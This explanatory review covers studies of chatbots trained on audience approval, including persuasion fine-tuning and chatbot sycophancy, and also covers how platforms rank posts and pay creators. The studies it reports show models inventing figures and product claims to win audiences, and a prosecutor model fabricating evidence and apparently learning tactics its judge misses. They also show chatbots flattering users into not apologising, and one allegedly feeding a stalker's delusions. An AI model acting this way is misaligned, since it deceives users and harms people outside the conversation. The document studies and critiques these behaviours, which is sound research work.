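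For each of 1,024 sources, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou used the choices in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and discards the other.
- **Text feedback** does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 people thought.

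If *P* is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, training reduces one of these quantities:

rejection fine-tuning: −ln *P*(winning version)

text feedback: −ln *P*(winning version) − [ln *P*(thoughts of person 1) + … + ln *P*(thoughts of person 20)]

A vote against a model's pitch for a phone case shows only that the pitch lost, while text feedback could also teach the model that several shoppers wanted to know what the case was made of.

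The trained model then competed against the untrained one on 1,024 new sources. El and Zou report the excess win rate, which is the trained model's share of the audience's choices minus 50 percentage points. A score of 7.5 means the audience chose the trained model 57.5% of the time.

The researchers checked for harm by asking GPT-4o a fixed question, called a probe, about each message. The sales probe checks for practices that consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. The disinformation probe, used on speeches and posts, checks for any number or quantity that isn't in the source. Two more probes cover populist phrases such as "take back" and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

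In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the figure as 80. In another, a pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned.

### The headline figures and the matched ones

The table gives the results for each model and training method. RFT stands for rejection fine-tuning and TFB for text feedback. "False claims" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks. "Other harm" means populism in elections and unsafe encouragement on social media.

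| Task | Model and method | Excess win rate | False claims, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, RFT | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen, TFB | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama, RFT | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama, TFB | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen, RFT | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen, TFB | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
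| Elections | Llama, RFT | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, TFB | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, RFT | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen, TFB | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, RFT | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, TFB | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

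The paper's abstract misleadingly pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.26 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.93 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

The abstract's election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's gain of 4.87 points came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, and Qwen gained only 2.41 points. The abstract's social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

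The abstract also gives the gains in percentage points but the harms as relative increases, which makes the harms look larger. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, or 3.1 percentage points. About 48 of every 1,000 posts contained an unsupported number after training, compared with 17 before. That rate would be a serious problem on a platform that carries millions of posts. But the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to only about three more deceptive pitches in every 1,000.

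A change that small could be due to chance. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times and flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them, so the rate varied between checks by more than the supposed effect of training. The rise in Qwen's disinformation is much clearer, since the three checks found rates of 1.56% to 1.76% before training and 4.69% to 4.89% after it. The checks repeated only the scoring, so a second training run might give a different result.

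El and Zou describe a trade-off between success and honesty, but their results don't always fit it. Qwen made more misleading sales claims but won almost no extra customers. Llama won more likes while putting fewer unsupported numbers in its posts.

Even in Qwen's posts, unsupported numbers can explain only part of the success. The extra posts containing them made up 3.1% of the total. If each had gone from winning half of the audience's choices to winning all of them, the excess win rate would have risen by only 1.6 points, far less than the observed 7.5. Other falsehoods may also have helped, since this probe detects only quantities and would miss them. But most of the gain could have come from harmless changes, such as clearer or livelier writing.

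### How realistic is the audience?

The simulated people had short biographies, and some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. They saw the two posts but not the article, so they couldn't check a death toll. In the game between creators, an invented number is a trick that puts nobody off if nobody can detect it. Real readers may know the facts or see corrections, though many scroll past a post without checking anything.

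El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The models won by similar or larger margins. Populism and misleading sales claims still rose, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and method and rose only for Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%.

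The 2.70% is the rate for the untrained Qwen, which scored 1.66% in the first experiment. The choice of audience can't have affected posts written before any training, so the difference is a warning that these rates can vary by chance. The untrained Llama's rate also differed, at 5.86% compared with 7.78% in the first experiment. Llama's apparent improvement in the first experiment may therefore be due in large part to an unusually bad starting score. Qwen's rise is substantial from either starting point.

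The disinformation probe would flag a correct figure from the model's training data and miss a false accusation that contained no numbers, such as the story about the dentist. People checked 20 examples per probe and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for each of four probes and on 16 for the unsafe encouragement probe.

El and Zou also tested one of their models on human shoppers. Participants saw pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy. They picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate the simulated audience had predicted.

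The experiment is good evidence that simulated shoppers can teach a model to write pitches that people prefer. The result is less certain than the statistical test suggests, because the test assumes that all 925 choices were independent, when they came from only 38 people judging 49 products. Nobody spent any money, and the experiment didn't cover speeches or social media posts. It also measured only persuasion, and the trained Llama's pitches were barely more misleading than the untrained model's, so the result can't show that real shoppers reward deception.

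### Rewarding persuasion itself

Courtroom evidence makes invented claims easier to detect than they are in a sales pitch. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror and stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability over three rounds.

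With a juror who began 10% convinced of the defendant's guilt, training the Qwen3-4B prosecutor increased the average rise in that belief from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, which would harm the defendant in a real trial.

Calling a model deceptive suggests that it knows its claims are false. Wei and colleagues tested this by showing models the claims they had invented as prosecutor and asking whether each was an accurate fact about the case. Models became worse at spotting the inventions as training went on, and were worse still when answering as the prosecutor. Some inventions were therefore mistakes rather than lies. Williams and colleagues had earlier let their therapy chatbot reason in private before it answered. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect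 how a model reaches its answer.

After extra training, the prosecutor model could identify fabrications almost perfectly, but it still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Written guidance and honest examples helped at first, but their effect faded as training continued.

A direct penalty, which subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic, worked better. A prosecutor who raised the chance of conviction from 10% to 80% using two kinds would earn 0.1 instead of 0.7. The penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics per case by more than half. Persuasion still improved by about a quarter, much less than without the penalty. The same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutor may partly have learned to use tactics that this model doesn't detect.

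The largest test with real people suggests that false claims may not be what persuades them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, a method similar to the one Chai had used to keep users talking. With open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

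By contrast, fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points, with no clear change in persuasion. Making many factual claims persuaded people best, whether or not they were true. When instructed to use many facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate.

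When Hackenburg and colleagues also told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, they found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than the same number of true ones. A developer might therefore be able to penalise falsehoods without making a model much less persuasive, provided that the model can find enough true claims to make.

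## Who else is affected when a chatbot takes its user's side?

A chatbot can harm someone outside the conversation without saying anything false. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may decide not to apologise if the chatbot tells him he behaved reasonably. Training on users' approval pushes models towards such replies. The main study of their effects, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), measured how often chatbots side with their users, then tested how people react.

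### Comparing 11 models with people

The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the forum had decided that they were.
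- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

They then calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = affirming replies/(affirming replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models also sided with 51% of the forum posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's best-known finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the models' rate on the requests for advice was more than twice the human one.

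The endorsement rate excludes replies that took no clear position, and the median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. When the researchers counted every reply, almost all the models still endorsed users more than people did, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The forum result is harder to interpret. Every poster in the sample had lost the vote, and the models had to answer with only a verdict, so random verdicts would have sided with half of the posters. The models sided with 51% on average, which therefore doesn't show a bias towards users. Their individual rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

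A better test would give a model both sides of the same quarrel. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes such a test, part of the ELEPHANT benchmark. In one example, someone is angry that their mother went out to a sports bar without making dinner. If a model says the child did nothing wrong when the child asks, and says the same of the mother when she asks, it is siding with whoever is typing. Because the test compares the model's two answers, it doesn't need a forum to judge who was right.

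Cheng and colleagues tested models available in 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for what the user was inclined to do than against it. The imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024.

### Three experiments on apologising

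Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. The first also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had written all the replies. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

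Participants then rated, on scales up to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much agreeable replies changed each rating compared with disapproving ones.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
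| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants whose chatbot took their side felt 25% to 62% more in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who read disapproving replies. The effects were smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use.

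Participants who had imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

Neither a warm tone nor the supposed source of a reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The agreeable replies had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. These replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason they discouraged apologies.

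### The sister-in-law at Christmas

In one of the four dilemmas, which the preprint includes in full, a man at his brother's house for Christmas tells his parents, and later his siblings, that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news from her husband and cries for the rest of the day. The man asks whether he was in the wrong.

The disapproving reply says he was in the wrong, because he could have told his parents privately at a better time. The agreeable one says he handled the situation "as cautiously as possible" and shouldn't feel guilty.

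Suppose a real user in his position gets the agreeable reply. He likes it, gives it a thumbs-up and comes back with his next problem, so the company's figures improve. But his sister-in-law doesn't get the apology she might otherwise have had. Her loss is an externality, while any harm he does to his relationship with his brother is an internality.

### An ally compared with a critic

The experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot persuading people to apologise, rather than from the supportive one discouraging them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found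 that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either. The researchers chose fairly minor disputes in which either side might have a point. Some participants probably owed no apology, and the critic gave those participants bad advice.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an additional experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people had one conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise, but it suggests that an agreeable chatbot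 may harm the other person less than the comparison with a critic implies.

The *Science* study also measured what people intended after a single session, not whether they actually apologised. Longer use could have a larger effect. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that models tend to become more sycophantic the longer someone uses them.

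### Which people should a chatbot resemble?

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human standard used for comparison. Strangers on a forum may judge more harshly than people do face to face, and Meng writes that humans are "also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

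Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right standard depends on the role a chatbot plays, and that people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their standard because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether close friends would be more or less agreeable than strangers.

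The debate about standards matters more for the comparison between models and people than for the experiments. Participants who read agreeable replies were less willing to apologise than those who read critical ones, regardless of what a good friend would have said.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, also studied longer use by assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

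By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They spent no less time with others, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

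If people find their friends and relatives less satisfying, those friends and relatives may suffer too. But Ibrahim and colleagues questioned only the users, so we don't know whether anyone close to them noticed a difference.

### Evidence that agreeable advice can moderate decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Some affected other people, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes.

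About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the participant was already inclined to do, but talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The effect was similar for moral and other decisions. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. A more sycophantic version, in which 77% of the considerations supported the participant's inclination, left people about as far apart as those who had decided alone.

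One explanation is that users learn something even from slanted advice and allow for the slant. But more moderate choices aren't always better for other people. If a chatbot persuades a selfish person to send a stranger more money and a generous person to send less, strangers may receive the same amount on average.

These decisions also differ from a family quarrel because the chatbot could explain a game's rules and risks, but it can't tell a user what their sister would say. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may be more harmful where people's identities are at stake, and they cite Cheng and colleagues' work on conflict.

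The two later studies also suggest different user preferences. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% preferred to keep using the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. Since the ordinary version was already sycophantic, people may like some agreement but not want more than they get now.

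### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. Software judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of all these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they didn't.

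Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and says that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. It measured this on conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. That may overstate the improvement, and Anthropic can't say how much of it came from the new examples. It also has no data on what users did after their conversations, or on what happened to the people they had discussed.

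A lawsuit filed in California in April 2026 alleges much more serious harm to an outsider. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an anonymous woman says GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he allegedly sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She says she reported the abuse to OpenAI, which called it serious but took no further action. OpenAI said it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. The court has not yet tested these claims, and a man determined to harass someone might have done so without a chatbot.

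### When support helps

Sometimes the user is in the right. Someone whose partner blames them for everything may need to hear that they did nothing wrong, and a chatbot trained to find fault could add to the harm. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people felt more emotionally supported by a sycophantic chatbot than by a neutral one.

Support can also help the other party, because a person who feels understood may find it easier to admit a mistake. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), one clinician thought validation was necessary, and another found agreement helpful when it encouraged accountability. Others said that constant agreement leaves a client's thinking unchallenged and helps them avoid the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to critical ones, though the conversations they studied were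 not about personal conflicts.

A chatbot can acknowledge someone's feelings without accepting their version of events. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, scores the two separately. In its example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and asks for help with a complaint. A good reply would recognise the leader's frustration and point out that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. A test that measured only sycophancy would give a cold reply a good score as long as it didn't accept the accusation.

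Making models less agreeable can cause other problems. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models which seem less sycophantic also tend to be less likely to change their answers when a reliable source gives them good reason to. If a user adds that his sister has already forgiven him, such a model might keep telling him to apologise.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tries to account for people outside the conversation by having a model simulate, during training, the views of everyone involved in a conflict. The paper warns that this method could produce a chatbot that criticises users who did nothing wrong. The simulated views may also reflect stereotypes, since the model has to infer, for example, a sister's views from her brother's description of her.

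## Can platforms and developers aim at something better than engagement?

A company that doubts its click data can ask users which posts or replies they value. It can also change how it ranks posts, pays creators and decides when to release a model. Some of these changes measurably benefit users, but few include any measure of harm to non-users.

### Asking people what they want to see

Several platforms ask a small random sample of users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" A model then learns to predict how other users would answer, and the platform adds these predictions to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. At one platform, the predictions correlated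 at only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Even rough predictions can help, though. When Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter showed users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

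The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users wanted to see the algorithm's selections slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted to see its political selections less (−0.18).

The researchers then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

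Asking users what they value can therefore correct harm to users, but it leaves out people who are not asked. A Democrat can say that she doesn't want to read attacks on Democrats, but the Republicans attacked in other tweets have no say in what she sees. Patients who read the false story about their dentist might well call it worth their time, because they think it saved them from a fraud. A question such as Facebook's "good for the world" prompts users to consider other people, but these patients would still answer it wrongly.

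The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, and nobody used it. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack the other side greatly reduced hostility, without showing people more tweets from their own side. This worked because the tie-breaking rule added a standard that participants' answers didn't contain.

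A platform could also bring its feed closer to users' values by changing the weights on the actions it already records. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's stated values with the values expressed in posts they responded to:

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
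|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to posts they object to. Yet the 2023 code that Epstein and colleagues cite shows that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Lowering that weight might help, but the study didn't test this, and its correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

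### Rewarding approval from opposing groups

Bridging means favouring posts that people from opposed groups approve of. In one simple version, a post's score is the lower of its approval rates in two groups. These figures are invented:

| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on group B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Report on flood repairs | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
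| False story about the dentist | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack above the flood report, and bridging reverses their order. This gives members of group B some protection from posts they never see. The dentist gets no protection, because both groups believe the story.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed the feeds of American desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds stayed the same.

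One method, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that an AI model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Two others moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The remaining methods added news from 95 outlets or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

Across all five methods, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The overall effect on the polarisation index was small, at 0.027 standard deviations. Polarisation fell clearly under two methods: adding news, and combining constructive posts with less outrage. Diverse Approval, the closest to strict bridging, had no clear effect. The researchers examined ten main outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would appear statistically significant by chance.

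With these changes, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. A company guided only by its users' satisfaction would have rejected the changes, even though they made people feel warmer towards political opponents.

In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that more user testing might have improved the experience, or that news about the other side is simply unpleasant to read. Some of its members are now building similar feeds for users of the social network Bluesky.

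### Moving hostile posts down

Reranking can also target harmful posts directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how often 1,256 X users saw politically hostile posts. An AI model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

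The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes a ten-day experiment. The researchers left participants' feeds alone for the first three days, then moved hostile posts down for some and added more for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. People who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

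This method takes outsiders into account because it demotes hostility even when readers enjoy it. But somebody has to define hostility, and a platform that defines it badly could bury fair criticism of a politician. The researchers measured only readers' feelings, so we don't know whether the readers treated their opponents any better.

The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. According to ScienceBlog, they responded slightly more often to the posts they saw.

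Companies that run short tests may overestimate how much engagement they lose by ranking for quality. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Facebook removed some of its quality signals for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. However, these changes mostly concerned material that annoys viewers, such as clickbait, so the results don't show that a platform would recover the engagement it lost by demoting a false story that viewers like.

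Giving up engagement ranking altogether reduces use more and doesn't guarantee a less abusive feed. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and the rate of mildly abusive posts was about 8% higher. Ranked feeds usually include quality filters that a simple chronological feed lacks. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023 increased engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction.

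### Paying creators differently

Ranking affects creators' income indirectly, but a platform can also change what it pays them. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a bonus that favours human work without requiring the platform to detect AI.

In the model, a creator can make something to their own taste at a cost, or use AI to make something for nothing without choosing exactly what comes out. If the subject is a dog playing with a tennis ball, AI might produce too many golden retrievers and too few greyhounds. A creator's income from an item is:

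income = (1 − *γ*)(*p*/*q*)^*α*

Here *γ* is the share of revenue the platform keeps, *p* is the demand for that kind of item and *q* is its supply. The parameter *α* determines how strongly income responds to scarcity. Scarce items earn more, so the platform pays a fixed bonus for every item whose income passes a threshold. AI items can qualify too, but most are of the common kind.

The table applies Chaimanowong's formulas to a case in which half the audience wants greyhounds, but only 10% of AI pictures show them. Here *α* is 0.5, and making a picture by hand costs as much as it would earn if supply matched demand. The threshold is 1.2 times this cost, and the bonus is 0.79 times it.

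| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show greyhounds | 14% | 35% |
| Pictures made with AI | 95% | 73% |
| Engagement, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 99% |

Chaimanowong argues that such a bonus can raise the platform's profit, but this depends on how much revenue the platform keeps. In this example, a platform that kept 45% would spend about five times as much on bonuses as it gained in revenue. Even a tiny bonus would pay for itself only if the platform kept more than about 64%. Chaimanowong puts the share that Meta and YouTube usually keep at 30% to 45%.

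The bonus also rewards meeting any unmet demand, however harmful. If many people wanted sexual pictures of a particular actress and few existed, a new one would earn a high income and qualify for the bonus.

Platforms have mostly withheld payment instead. Social Media Today reports that YouTube has limited payments for AI copies of other creators' work and X has done the same for deepfakes. YouTube still allows AI videos that follow its rules (McClure, 2026, *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy*). Withholding payment weakens a financial motive, but the people who saved Civitai's banned models received no reward from the site.

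YouTube also closed 16 channels in January 2026, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). People who complain of unfair treatment include "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but never appear on camera. They say YouTube's algorithm now favours videos with a visible host. A historian who narrates over old maps could therefore lose viewers without using AI.

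It is unclear how many human creators have lost views or income this way. Detection software has made such mistakes with some LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT's release. YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about the survey's accuracy and concerns that Google could use the answers to train its video models.

### Labels, filters and narrower reach

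A label helps viewers decide how far to trust a video, if it appears. AI Forensics found labels on only about half of the AI videos in its TikTok searches. Labels do much less for the person depicted, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

Pinterest has added a filter that lets users see less AI content, but few people change such settings. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A filter that is off by default may therefore have little effect on what creators earn from slop. It also leaves a harmful picture visible to everyone who hasn't turned it on.

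Platforms can exclude AI content from recommendations without relying on users' choices. Snapchat has said it will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, and Deezer already excludes AI tracks it detects. This can protect outsiders because fewer people come across a harmful video, although users can still send it to one another. Exclusion also penalises harmless work, such as an animation by someone who can't draw.

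### Testing and limiting a model before release

A chatbot developer can refuse to release a model that fails a sycophancy test, no matter how much users like the model. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI focused mostly on malicious users. The company used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress.

After the failed update, OpenAI promised to let such problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, but it published its account too early to show whether the policy works. The trial of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, is better evidence that such a rule can change a decision, because the trial excluded a prompt that increased sycophancy even though retention was acceptable.

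A release test detects only the problems it covers. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained passed standard tests while harming the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. To protect people outside the conversation, a developer could require a model to pass a test like ELEPHANT's before release, which gives the model both sides of the same quarrel. A model could pass by criticising everyone, so the test would also need cases in which one person is clearly right.

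Developers also limit how far training can push a model towards high scores. Many subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, multiplied by a number *β*. With the usual measure of distance, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

Here *r* is the reply's score, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply, and the reward model scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. With *β* = 0.5, the chance of flattery rises to 88%. With a stronger penalty, *β* = 2, it rises only to 62%. No value of *β* brings it below 50%, because the flattering reply still scores higher.

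A limit of this kind helps when a reward model makes mistakes about unfamiliar replies, as probably happened with Meta's V12, but it can't correct one that accurately predicts users' approval of replies that harm someone else.

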